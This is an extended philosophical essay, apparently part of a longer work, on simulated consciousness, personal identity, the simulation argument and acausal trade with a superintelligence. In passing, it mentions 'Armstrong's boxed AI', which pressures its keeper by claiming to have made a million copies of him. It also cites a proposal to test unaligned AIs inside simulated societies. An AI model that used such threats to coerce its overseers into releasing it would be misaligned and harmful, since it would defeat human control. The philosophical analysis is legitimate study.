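But Chalmers finds that an object can easily meet both requirements. It needs a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position it is put in. While the dial is at 1, the ticks of the clock stand for A, B, C and so on, as before. If the dial had been at 2, the first tick would have stood for D, the second for A, and the third for B. An object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. A videotape of your life also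 goes through the right sequence, but it cannot respond to anything.

When a machine takes input, its next state depends on what it receives. A clock and a dial ignore their input, so they are no longer enough to implement the machine, but an object that records all its inputs can still trivially count as implementing it. Each history of inputs leaves the object in a different physical state, which can stand for whatever state the machine should be in after that history. Chalmers compares a device that always prints 0 with one that checks whether a number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second. By the same standard, anyone who behaved exactly as you do and carried a video camera and a dial would be running the same computation as your mind.

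Chalmers solves this by requiring internal structure. A brain's state consists of the states of billions of parts that affect one another, so he describes a mind as a combinatorial state automaton, a machine whose overall state is a list of the states of its parts. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must respond to one another correctly from every possible combination of states. Even 300 parts that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a rock has no chance of behaving correctly from all of them.

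An object could still falsely pass as running a computation if each of its regions recorded the earlier states of all the others, but these records would grow impossibly fast. For a machine with three parts, they would triple in length at every step and be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long after 100 steps. An object that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

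This is a good but incomplete answer to Putnam. Chalmers admits that the impossibly large cheats still satisfy his definition, and he leaves open what extra condition would exclude them. He also worries that requiring a separate region for each part is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that some systems may implement several complex automata at once, so each might have several minds. He thinks this counts against the idea that computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts that one computer could have two minds if it ran two suitable programs. If so, a superintelligence might create people it never intended to simulate.

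The most serious dispute is about whether the transitions a machine never uses matter to consciousness. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. This revives the problem if your experiences depend only on what actually happens in your brain. Maudlin (1989) asked whether blocking an idle connection could change what someone experiences. It is hard to see how it could. Yet if we cut every connection that is idle during one minute of a simulated brain's life, only a fixed sequence of states remains, and the rock has that too.

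An opponent can therefore use Chalmers's own method against him, by cutting the idle connections one at a time and asking when consciousness fades. Chalmers can reply that this destroys the brain's functional organisation, so his principle no longer applies. That reply is consistent, but it means that connections that do nothing determine whether the brain is conscious. Chalmers says Maudlin's argument needs a thorough treatment of its own, which he does not give.

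### If rocks can run rewards

Some writers accept that almost anything can contain a mind. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man runs a simulated copy of himself, with the copy's moments calculated out of order and on widely scattered computers. The copy notices no difference. The man concludes that if a mind can put its own scattered moments together, it does not need the computers, because dust scattered through the universe will contain the same patterns. This idea became known as the dust theory. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a similar view in his 1998 essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*. He argued that a simulated world exists for the people in it whether or not anyone runs it, and that anything can be interpreted as a simulation of any possible world.

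If the dust theory is true, rocks are already running your reward and every possible punishment, whatever you did and whatever any superintelligence decides. You would have no reason to please a superintelligence, since it could not bring about any experience that did not already exist. The theory has the same drawback as Lewis's plentiful worlds, but it doesn't need any world besides our own.

It also makes the order in our experience surprising. Most patterns that someone could read into dust would be chaotic, even among those that contain a person with your memories. Egan himself has given this as a reason to reject the theory, saying that our universe is much more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers.

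Alexander's view of consciousness is too close to the dust theory to fit his story. If consciousness is a mathematical object, as he suggests, his multiverse already contains every continuation of your experience, including the pleasant ones. The merged being cannot add to them by running a computer. At most it could make a pleasant continuation count for more, if running something more often has that effect.

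Anyone who wants the superintelligence to matter therefore needs a demanding account of computation, like Chalmers's. On such an account, a particular machine must actually have the causal structure of a person's mind for as long as the reward lasts. This makes some shortcuts open to a finite superintelligence riskier. It might predict what you will do by reasoning about people like you, without anything in its memory corresponding to your neurons. That could be enough for a trade, but it would not create anyone to reward. A program that looks up its replies in an enormous table would also behave like a person without being organised like one. Chalmers's argument gives us reason to think that a simulated person is conscious only if the simulation preserves the brain's organisation in enough detail to fix everything the person would do.

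### Three views of survival

Even if the simulated person is conscious, it may not be you. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin's experiences are just like yours, but if someone kills you and spares the twin, you still die. On his view, having the same organisation is enough for having the same kind of experiences, but not for being the same person.

On the bodily view of identity, you survive only if your brain or your living body does, so a simulation made after your death would be someone else, however much it resembled you. On the psychological view, you survive if a later person's memories, intentions and character are continuous with yours in the right way, which usually means that your earlier mental states caused the later ones. If a future superintelligence scanned your brain and ran a simulation from the scan, the simulated person could count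 as you, because their memories would come from your life.

Uploading a person without destroying the original is a problem for the psychological view. Chalmers imagines a computer running a copy of Dave, called DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, goes on living. It seems obvious that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But then why would killing BioDave turn DigiDave into Dave? Some philosophers answer that you survive as whichever later person is your closest continuer, so DigiDave becomes Dave only if he has no closer rival. On this theory, it helps that Alexander's merged being starts simulating you just as you die, because no living original is then a closer rival. But if many superintelligences start equally good copies of you at that moment, none of them is the closest.

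Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive if a computer took over from his brain, but says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy the brain.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with some future person, whether or not that person is you. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. But it would be strange to consider this as bad as death, since you would have survived if only one of the halves had. Parfit also thought it didn't matter much how the continuity came about, so a machine that destroyed your body and built a replica on Mars would preserve what matters.

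Parfit's view makes it easier for a simulation to matter to you, since the simulated person need not be you. But on both his view and the psychological one, there is a special difficulty if the superintelligence can't receive any signal from us, because it has to work out your memories from physics. Your childhood did not cause the simulated person's memories of it, even indirectly, so the two of you are connected only by similarity. Distance itself is not the problem. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers responds to philosophers who say that people cannot jump from place to place. He points out that Yale University once moved from Wethersfield to New Haven, and might have done so by decree, without passing through the places in between. But the decree would still have caused the move, and a decree cannot have effects in another universe.

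| | Copy made from records of your life | Copy in a universe that nothing here can affect | You are already simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily view | Someone else | Someone else | You survive if your simulated body counts as your body |
| Psychological view | You, if the records are good enough | Probably someone else, because your life did not cause its memories | You survive if the simulation continues |
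| Parfit's view | As good as survival, if the records are good enough | Doubtful, unless similarity alone is enough | What matters continues with the simulation |

The view that similarity alone is enough for a later person to be you has unwelcome results, though there is an argument for it. If it hardly matters what kind of cause connects you to that person, perhaps it doesn't matter whether there is one. But then you would have no selfish reason to mind dying as long as you had an exact twin. In an infinite universe you probably do have exact twins, so you would have little to fear from death even without a superintelligence.

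Chalmers is sympathetic to a more extreme view than Parfit's. He suspects that if there is no deep fact about survival, you have no special reason to care about your future self, although he finds that he cannot stop caring about his own. On this view, you have as much reason to care about a simulated person's reward as about your own old age, but only because you have no special reason to care about either.

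### Would a thousand copies hold most of you?

Alexander tries to avoid the need for a causal link by moving your consciousness into the simulation. He treats identical copies as a single consciousness, so he thinks that if a thousand copies of you were run and their experiences then changed, most of your consciousness would go with the copies. By the arithmetic in *The Hour I First Believed*, the share would be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

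One commenter on the essay asked whether he would at once become half as conscious on Earth if someone made an exact replica of him on the Moon. If so, a person could send a signal faster than light by creating and destroying replicas of a friend near a distant star, provided that anyone could detect the friend's consciousness changing.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) examines the assumption behind Alexander's idea. He asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel the same, or share one experience. He calls these views Duplication and Unification, and argues for Duplication.

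Bostrom's moral argument is that copying a brain in severe pain seems wrong because it creates more pain, whereas on Unification the copy adds none. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, so on Unification nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. He also argues that Unification would stop us from learning about an infinite universe. If the background radiation left by the Big Bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, most people who measure it will get 2.7, but a few will get 3.1 by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 only because that experience is more common when that is true. On Unification each precise experience exists only once, however many people have it, so neither reading is more common than the other.

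A reply on a mailing list, *Re: Bostrom Paper* (2008), calls the moral argument "wishful thinking". The criticism is partly fair, because a view can be true and still have awful consequences for ethics. The argument about evidence is stronger. Someone who accepts Unification in an infinite universe seems to lose her justification for trusting the measurements that led her to believe the universe was infinite. *Re: Bostrom Paper* says that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others, but that brings back a way of counting experiences, which is what Bostrom wanted.

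Alexander's conclusion doesn't follow on either view. On Duplication, the superintelligence creates a thousand new streams of experience and yours stays in your head, so changing the copies does nothing to you. On Unification, there is one stream at first. If the superintelligence changes all the copies in the same way, there are two, one in your brain and one that the thousand computers share. Running on a thousand computers doesn't make the second stream 99.9% of you.

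To get 99.9%, Alexander has to count each computer's experience separately and also treat all of them as yours. These two assumptions are consistent. Bostrom separates experiences from persons and allows that one person might have two identical experiences at once. But together they assume that exact similarity is enough to make a distant copy you, which the thousand copies were supposed to help establish. If similarity is enough, a superintelligence that waits until you die needs only one copy, because no original is left to outnumber.

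Copies could still make a reward larger. According to Duplication, a thousand happy copies have a thousand times as much happiness as one. To work out when one computer becomes two, Bostrom imagines a simulated mind running on a computer with thick copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and through every other component, and later moves the halves apart. Bostrom argues that the experience must double when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to a change without the other. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. So in his example, too, what could have happened helps to determine how many minds there are.

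If the insulation is imperfect and lets signals through at random, the halves are only partly independent. Bostrom concludes that there can be a fractional amount of experience, so a computer might have 1.78 copies of the same pain. A single computer with unreliable parts that happened to run correctly might have 0.85 of a copy. That pain would feel exactly the same as a full copy, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two.

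Bostrom's suggestion gives Joe, the patient with half his neurons replaced, another way to lose his experiences. The red he sees could stay just as bright while the amount of experience fell towards zero. Joe would then be right about how everything felt until the end, so the fading would not involve the massive error that Chalmers finds unbelievable. Bostrom does not say that silicon would have this effect, and his own examples depend on parts that are unreliable or half-separated, which Joe's chips don't have to be. But his suggestion weakens the best argument that a simulated person would be conscious. It weakens the switch argument less, because experiences of red and blue differ in how they feel, not in how much experience there is.

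## How likely it is that you are one of the simulated

A superintelligence that rewards conscious simulated people benefits you only if you are, or will be, one of them. You might already be living in one of its simulations. Philosophers usually approach that possibility through a simpler case, in which someone learns that they have an exact duplicate.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga described a villain, Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress on the Moon. He receives a message from some philosophers on Earth saying that they have made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the fortress. They will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. The philosophers cannot harm the real Dr Evil, who has to decide whether to surrender.

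Elga argued that if Dr Evil believes the message, his credence that he is the duplicate should be 1/2, which gives him a strong reason to surrender. A simplified version of the argument uses a coin. Let a be his credence that he is the original, and suppose the philosophers also toss a fair coin that affects nothing. He then has four possibilities to consider:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is the original | a/2 | a/2 |
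| He is the duplicate | (1 − a)/2 | (1 − a)/2 |

Now suppose the philosophers put both men to sleep, then wake only the original if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Exactly one man wakes either way, so waking is no evidence about the coin, and whoever wakes should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. He is in the same position as a man in the first case who learns that he is either the original with heads or the duplicate with tails. Those two possibilities must then be equally likely, so a/2 = (1 − a)/2, and a = 1/2. If Dr Evil were certain that he was the original, he would have to be certain on waking that a fair coin had landed heads.

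In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends the same answer by considering how the two men would disagree. If you are 70% confident that you are the safe one, your duplicate, who has the same evidence, is 70% confident that he is. Both men exist whichever one you are, so the hypothesis that you are the original doesn't describe a simpler world.

With n duplicates, the credence that you are one of them rises to n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine duplicates and 0.999 for 999. Armstrong's boxed AI uses this reasoning when it tells its keeper that it has made a million copies of him.

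### Bostrom's three possibilities

Nobody has sent us a message like Dr Evil's. Bostrom's 2003 argument uses forecasts about technology instead. He calls a civilisation posthuman when it has most of the technology that physical laws allow, and he considers posthuman civilisations that simulate the history of people like their ancestors. Let

- P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become posthuman,
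- I be the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running such simulations, and
- N be the average number of simulated histories that each interested civilisation runs.

For every real history there are then, on average, P × I × N simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

f = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1).

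Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become posthuman and only 1% of those are interested, but that each interested one runs a million simulated histories. Then P × I × N = 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f = 100/101, or about 99%. A planet-sized computer could run so many histories that f would be close to 1 unless P or I was almost zero. (Civilisations that never run simulations might have far larger populations than those that do, which would make f smaller. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction in 2011 to deal with this.)

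Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Civilisations like ours almost always die out before becoming posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of this kind.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

He does not conclude that the third is true. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a figure of about 20% from his later work, while Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reads the 2003 paper as supporting a figure of roughly one in three.

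*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues for the second possibility. If simulated people build simulations of their own, as in the chain that Neukart and colleagues describe, the computer that runs them all may fail or its owners may switch it off. A civilisation that suspects it is simulated therefore risks its own existence by running simulations, so a prudent one will not run any.

This is a reason to expect fewer simulations, but one imprudent civilisation could still run millions. A careful civilisation could also end each simulation before the people in it learned to build their own. The danger exists only if the civilisation that is deciding is itself simulated, so the more confident it becomes that nobody runs simulations, the less it has to fear from running one.

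Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people. He concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably simulated. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance that simulated humans can have experiences, and only a 10% chance that anyone makes many of them. If these are independent, she should still think there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Chalmers has put the chance that we are simulated at 25% or more. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts it between 0.1% and 1%.

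### Thomas's argument from expected numbers

On Bostrom's reasoning, we are probably simulated only if simulated people probably outnumber everyone else. Thomas thinks we have little evidence that they do, and that it is hard to see how we could get any. Even if you found that your world contained far more simulated people than people like you, your world might itself be a simulation, and then you would have no idea how many unsimulated people there are outside it.

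Thomas therefore uses our evidence only on the assumption that we are unsimulated, when our physics and history describe the real world. He proves that

odds that you are simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, given that you are unsimulated.

He counts only people who live on something much like 21st-century Earth. The expected ratio is an average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be high even when the actual ratio is probably zero.

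Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that our descendants will produce a million simulated people like us for each unsimulated one, and that otherwise they will produce none. The expected ratio is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The table shows how likely the possibilities are relative to one another:

| | No simulations | A million simulated people for each unsimulated one |
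|---|---|---|
| You are unsimulated | 999 | 1 |
| You are simulated | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The top row shows the proportions we started with. In the right-hand column, you are a million times as likely to be simulated as not, by the same indifference reasoning as in Dr Evil's case. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 1,000,000 to 999 + 1, or 1,000 to 1. They could be higher, because the table leaves out other simulations, such as those run by creatures whose world is nothing like ours.

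The answer depends heavily on what the 1 in 1,000 measures. In the table, it is the chance of many simulations *given that you are unsimulated*. If it is instead your credence in many simulations before you assume anything about yourself, your credence that you are simulated is just under 1 in 1,000, since you can't be simulated if there are no simulations. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because almost everyone in a world full of simulations is simulated, so learning that you were unsimulated would be strong evidence that simulations were rare. In the second calculation, it would reduce the chance of many simulations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a billion.

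Thomas has a good reason to start from the first number when the uncertainty is about the future. If you are an ordinary person living before anyone has run these simulations, your best forecast of what our descendants will do seems the right number to use, just as 1/2 is the right credence in heads before anyone tosses a fair coin.

But starting there has a strange result when the doubt is about philosophy. Suppose a woman would give computational functionalism a credence of 0.5 if she assumed she was unsimulated, and thinks simulated people can be conscious only if it is true. Her doubt halves her expected ratio, from 1,000 to 500. By Thomas's formula, her odds of being simulated should then be at least 500 to 1, and so should her odds that functionalism is true. She would have become almost certain about one of the hardest questions in the philosophy of mind just by estimating how many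 simulated people there are. It seems more reasonable for her to treat 0.5 as her overall credence in functionalism, in which case her credence that she is simulated can't be higher than 0.5.

Very large ratios cause a similar difficulty. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that spreads through space could run 10⁵⁸ human lives, or 10⁴⁷ for each person who has lived so far. Even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that a civilisation would use them all to simulate our history would give odds of ten million to one that you are simulated. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10⁴⁰ from 1 in 10⁶⁰, but the second would make the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people negligible.

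Thomas argues that discovering a secret laboratory running quadrillions of such simulations would not necessarily make it more likely that we are simulated. Suppose the people in the real world run 100 simulated worlds, and the people in each of those run 100 more, which contain no simulations. There are then 10,101 worlds, 10,000 of them in the second layer. If you find simulations in your world, you can rule out those 10,000 simulated worlds, so yours must be either the real one or one of the 100 in the first layer.

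### What simulated people would see

The arguments from numbers depend on the assumption that you are a typical member of a group that includes many simulated people. But you know a great deal about yourself, and some of it might show that you are not typical.

Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, asks what general rule could support Bostrom's reasoning. A rule that your credence in having a property should always match the share of people who have it fails, because few people like spaghetti westerns but you may be sure that you do. Limiting the rule to properties you are unsure about doesn't help. Weatherson imagines a rational woman who knows that about 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is almost sure that nobody else has had quite that experience.

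Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if she is unsimulated and has had the experience, or is simulated and has not. Hardly anyone has had it, so about 90% of people are sumans. The woman doesn't know whether she is a suman, so by the rule she should be 90% confident that she is. She should also be 90% confident that she is simulated, so she must be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80% confident that she is both. But a simulated suman has not had the experience, so she would have to be at least 80% confident that she didn't stub her toe in the way she remembers.

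Weatherson answers the natural objection that "suman" is a contrived property by arguing that no purely formal test will separate it from ordinary ones, because we could just as well take "suman" as basic and define "simulated" in terms of it. He concludes that a person who knows that most people like her are simulated can be confident that she is not, without being irrational.

Elga's principle avoids Weatherson's objection because it concerns individuals instead of properties. As Builes states it, if several people in a world are in situations that fit all your evidence, you should give equal credence to being each of them. The woman's evidence includes her stubbed toe, so she should compare only people who have had that experience. But this restriction also gives her much less reason to think that she is simulated. If nobody in any simulation has had exactly her experience, she is the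 only person who fits her evidence.

Nearly all of us are in her position. Our descendants could simulate the 21st century a million times without reproducing the exact scratches on your kitchen table. But it would be absurd to conclude from those scratches that you are not simulated, since simulated people have scratched tables too.

To explain why it is absurd, we have to compare whole worlds, not just the people within one. Suppose there is one original history and nine simulated ones, and only one of the ten contains a table with your scratches. Nothing about the scratches suggests that they belong to the original, so before you saw them, each history was equally likely to contain them. Once you see them, your credence that you are in the original should be 1/10.

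This recovers Bostrom's answer, but only if we also judge that the ten arrangements were equally likely to begin with, which Elga's principle does not imply. That judgement is easy to accept for scratches and harder for bigger differences. Suppose our descendants will simulate only people with six fingers on each hand. You might take your five fingers as proof that you are not simulated. Or you might suspect that people with some other number of fingers created you and gave you misleading evidence about what simulated people are like. Few of us have any idea how likely such a world was to begin with.

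Thomas has the same problem when he chooses which people to count. If he counts everyone on a rough copy of 21st-century Earth, he must assume that the rest of your evidence makes little difference to how likely you are to be simulated. Counting only people who have all your evidence would make that assumption trivially true, but there may then be no simulated people to count.

The choice is especially hard if evidence includes more than how things seem. Weatherson notes that, on some theories of evidence, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from one who merely seems to see it. Thomas considers someone who knows that the universe around her is vast and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably not create all that empty space, so her knowledge would be strong evidence that she was unsimulated. Thomas tentatively replies that she may not be entitled to rely on this knowledge,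 because appearances alone make it likely that the empty space is fake. If his reply fails, an unsimulated person can justifiably be confident that she is unsimulated, even though a simulated person to whom everything seems the same will be wrongly confident of the same thing.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom trusts some of our evidence and doubts the rest without good reason. Bostrom relies on what we know about the physical limits of computing, but supposes that we have no good evidence that our hands are physically real. Birch thinks we know at least as much about our hands as about the limits of computers.

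A reader on LessWrong replied that Bostrom needs only the premise that if you are unsimulated, a fraction x of people are simulated. If the fraction is x, your credence that you are simulated should be x. If it isn't, the premise implies that you are simulated, so your credence should be 1. If you are unsure which is the case, your credence should be at least x.

Birch answered that this leaves out part of the evidence. What you have learned about computers is accurate in the first case and misleading in the second. Your evidence is much more likely to be accurate if you are unsimulated, so in the first case your credence that you are simulated could be well below x.

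Thomas's argument is less open to Birch's objection, because he relies on our knowledge of computers only on the assumption that we are unsimulated. If we are, that knowledge is as trustworthy as our knowledge of our hands. He still has to assume that having physical hands, or living in a vast universe, doesn't show that we are unsimulated.

Schwarz (2026), in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that indifference itself is the mistake. He compares the simulation argument with one about Boltzmann brains, which some physical theories predict will form by chance over an immense time, complete with false memories, and then vanish. There could be many more Boltzmann brains with your experiences than people who have really lived your life. If you were indifferent among them, you would conclude that you were probably a Boltzmann brain. But according to the same physics, we live on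 a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, which is not true of a Boltzmann brain. If you are one, you have no reason to trust the physics behind that conclusion. We must therefore give up either indifference or our trust in physics, and Schwarz gives up indifference.

Schwarz holds that we should start out giving almost no credence to situations in which our ordinary methods fail, just as we do with the possibility that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. He adds that rich, orderly experiences like ours are less likely in a simulation, since most programs that could generate experiences would generate fragmented ones. He questions the reply that simulators would want orderly results, asking why we should assume that anyone designed the simulation, or that we know what they would want.

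Chalmers distinguishes simulated people from Boltzmann brains. On his view, a table in a detailed simulation is a real table made of digital processes. A simulated woman who believes she is sitting at a table is therefore right, as she is about most of the physics of her world. She can conclude that she is simulated without rejecting the science that led her to that conclusion.

Schwarz accepts that this may save the simulation hypothesis from incoherence, but says it still adds a layer of reality that nobody has observed. He compares it to supposing that a café is full of angels who never interact with matter. The comparison seems unfair, because computers exist and are getting faster, which is some reason to expect simulations, and nothing similar supports the angels. But Chalmers's reply leaves a gap, because the simulated woman's science describes the computers in her own world, and she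 would need a further reason to think that computers outside it are similar.

Giving up indifference also creates a problem. Dr Evil's duplicate is on Earth and wrongly thinks he is on the Moon. If we should always dismiss the possibility that we are deceived, Dr Evil can ignore the message. But his duplicate will ignore it too, and the philosophers will torture the duplicate. Dr Evil shouldn't dismiss the possibility, because he has direct evidence that one of the two people in his position is a duplicate. Our evidence about simulations, by contrast, is a long forecast about what other beings will build, so it is reasonable to start with a low credence that we are simulated and to raise it sharply only if we learn something like what Dr Evil learned.

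### Small and brief simulations

Schwitzgebel argues that people who suspect they are simulated should give substantial credence to much smaller simulations, as well as to the whole-world simulation they usually imagine. A small simulation might contain one city, with false memories for everyone who seems to return from a trip. It might contain only you and your room, and run from five minutes ago until five minutes from now. We have little idea what a simulator would want, and smaller simulations need less computing power.

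This would make a reward less likely. If your simulation began five minutes ago, you never performed the kind acts you remember, and there may be no time to reward you if it ends in five minutes.

Chalmers thinks most of our credence should go to large simulations, because more people live in them. If there are a million simulations of one person for every simulation of a billion people, a simulated person is still 1,000 times as likely to be in a large one. He also doubts that small simulations are easy to make. If you remember a long video call with a friend in California, something had to generate your friend's side of the conversation, and that may require simulating your friend, and then your friend's friends.

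Schwitzgebel replies that large simulations may take far more resources than small ones, and that we run many small simulations but hardly ever model billions of individuals. Chalmers answers that his figure of a million to one already allows for the resources required.

Neither of them can know that figure, but we can work out what would follow if simulators used equal amounts of computing on the two kinds. Suppose a large simulation runs a billion people for 50 years and a small one runs a single person for five minutes. If each person takes the same amount of computing per minute and the surroundings take none, the large simulation uses as much computing as 5 × 10¹⁵ small ones. The small ones then contain about five million times as many people, but the same total number of minutes of experience. Thomas notes that these fractions should allow for time as well as people, since you can be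 unsure when you are as well as who you are. If we therefore count minutes of experience, a simulated person should give each kind a credence of 1/2. Chalmers's point about memories favours the large simulations, but not by enough to make the small ones negligible.

### Infinite populations

An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, in which case no fraction of them is simulated in any straightforward sense. Suppose we can number both groups 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we combine them into one list that includes everyone exactly once. If we alternate between the groups, half of any long stretch of the list is simulated. If we instead put 999 simulated people after each unsimulated one, the share is 99.9%, and if we put 999 unsimulated people after each simulated one, it is 0.1%.

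Indifference is also hard to apply to infinitely many people. Suppose there is an infinite row of numbered rooms, each with an exact duplicate of you inside. If you give every room the same credence above zero, the total for enough rooms will exceed 1. If you give every room zero, the credences seem to add up to zero, although you are certainly in one of the rooms. Weatherson took this as a reason to reject indifference. Builes would rather reject the rule that credences in infinitely many separate possibilities must add up, or else apply indifference only to finite groups. You can't work out from any of these solutions how likely you are to be simulated. Thomas simply assumes that the number of people is finite.

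We therefore need a measure, a rule that gives weights to infinitely many people, before we can use Bostrom's argument or Thomas's. If all the people are in one infinite space, as in Bostrom's account of the cosmic host, it seems natural to count those within a certain distance of some point and see how the simulated fraction changes as the distance grows. If the universe looks much the same everywhere, the fraction should settle at the same value whichever point we choose.

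How likely you are to be simulated is harder to estimate if simulated people live later than unsimulated ones, because the answer can then depend on how we count. Suppose each civilisation produces a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, but does so a million years after its unsimulated people live. Counting within one civilisation gives a ratio of a million to one. On some cosmological theories, however, new regions of space form at an increasing rate. Suppose the total number of unsimulated people who have ever lived therefore doubles every 50,000 years. In a million years it grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. If we count everyone who has lived up to any given date, there are then about as many unsimulated people as simulated ones. The first count gives a credence of about 0.999999 that you are simulated, and the second gives about 0.5.

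In the modal setting, Lewis's worlds have no position in space or time relative to one another, so we can't even count people by distance or date. Builes raises a more serious problem for anyone who combines modal realism with indifference across worlds. If an exact law of nature, together with the past, fixes the whole future, then only one world has our past and obeys that law forever. But for every positive real number r, there is a world that matches ours up to now and ends r seconds later. There are more of these worlds than there are whole numbers, and each contains someone with your evidence. If you are indifferent among all these people, you must give zero credence to being in the world that obeys the law, however well scientists have confirmed it. Lewis could limit indifference to people in one's own world, but then simulated people in other worlds would no longer affect how likely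 it is that you are simulated.

The worlds in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics come with weights, and simplicity might supply weights for the mathematical multiverse. With such weights, you can ask what share of people like you are in a rewarding superintelligence's simulations. Lewis's view has no such weights, so that share is undefined, even though every possible simulation exists.

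## Why a superintelligence would reward humans it cannot meet

Even if you are almost certainly in a simulation, you will get a reward only if whoever runs it wants to give you one. A superintelligence might want to because it is kind, meaning that it values human happiness for its own sake. Or it might reward humans in exchange for something they do.

### Kindness

A kind superintelligence needs no theory of acausal trade. It might look after humans as people feed birds in winter, without expecting anything back.

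In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes testing AIs inside simulated societies, which could be full of people who suffer. He would prefer to use actors, or simulated humans who feel nothing. If the AI would notice the difference, he thinks the simulators should give the simulated humans an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly end up glad to have lived.

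This may be the most believable motive for simulated reward, because many people already think that anyone who creates a conscious being owes it something. But everyone in the simulation would get this afterlife, as in Tipler's theory, so it gives nobody a reason to behave well. The duty also covers only the people the simulators created. A superintelligence that merely wished humans well could create new, happy ones instead, which would take far less information than working out who has lived on Earth.

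A kind superintelligence might instead care about what people deserve and reward only good people. Your conduct would then matter, but only because the superintelligence happened to have those values. If it had different values, you would have no bargain to rely on.

### What a trade needs

If the superintelligence is paying, it must get something in return. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* explains why such a bargain is fragile: the parties can't rely on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer. Each cooperates only because it knows that the other can somehow predict what it will do. A trade of this kind has four requirements:

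1. Prediction: each party can predict the other's choice well enough.
2. Dependence: each party's choice depends on its prediction, so that it keeps the bargain if it expects the other to, and otherwise doesn't.
3. Gain: each party prefers both keeping the bargain to neither keeping it.
4. Decision theory: each party's theory of rational choice treats this dependence as a reason to act, although neither can affect the other.

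A superintelligence beyond our horizon might want people here to be kind, and a woman here might want an afterlife. Both could gain, since she would usually give up little by being kind, and simulating fifty years of life would use almost none of a planet-sized computer's capacity. But this works only if the superintelligence, like the members of Alexander's pact, cares about what happens in places it can never reach.

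A superintelligence might well use a decision theory that supports acausal trade, since its designers might want it to be able to make such bargains. Humans are divided on Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Someone who agrees with these specialists has no reason to join an acausal trade, unless she thinks she may already be inside the superintelligence's simulation.

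The superintelligence may be able to model the woman, at least roughly, but she can't model it. Agents can also reach agreement through proofs about each other, which *Acausal normalcy* describes as more efficient than simulation. Such proofs would help two programs that could read each other's code, but no human has read a superintelligence's code.

She could still guess that a superintelligence would keep its side of the bargain, but she would probably make the same guess if it were going to cheat. It could then benefit from her kindness, withhold the afterlife and lose nothing. Its ability to predict her doesn't help, because its reason to reward her depends on her ability to predict it.

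Her guess doesn't have to be very good, however. Let q₁ be the share of people who would behave kindly if the superintelligence really rewarded kindness, and q₀ the share who would if it didn't. Let V be what one person's kindness is worth to it, and c the cost of one reward. It gains by rewarding kind people only if

(q₁ − q₀) × V > q₁ × c.

Suppose that 50% of people would be kind without a real reward (q₀) and 51% would be kind with one (q₁). The superintelligence has to reward the whole 51% to gain the extra 1%, so it must value a person's kindness more than 51 times as much as the resources a reward uses. That is possible if rewards use few resources. But if human beliefs about distant superintelligences are unconnected to what those superintelligences do, q₁ equals q₀, and rewards aren't worth giving however few resources they use.

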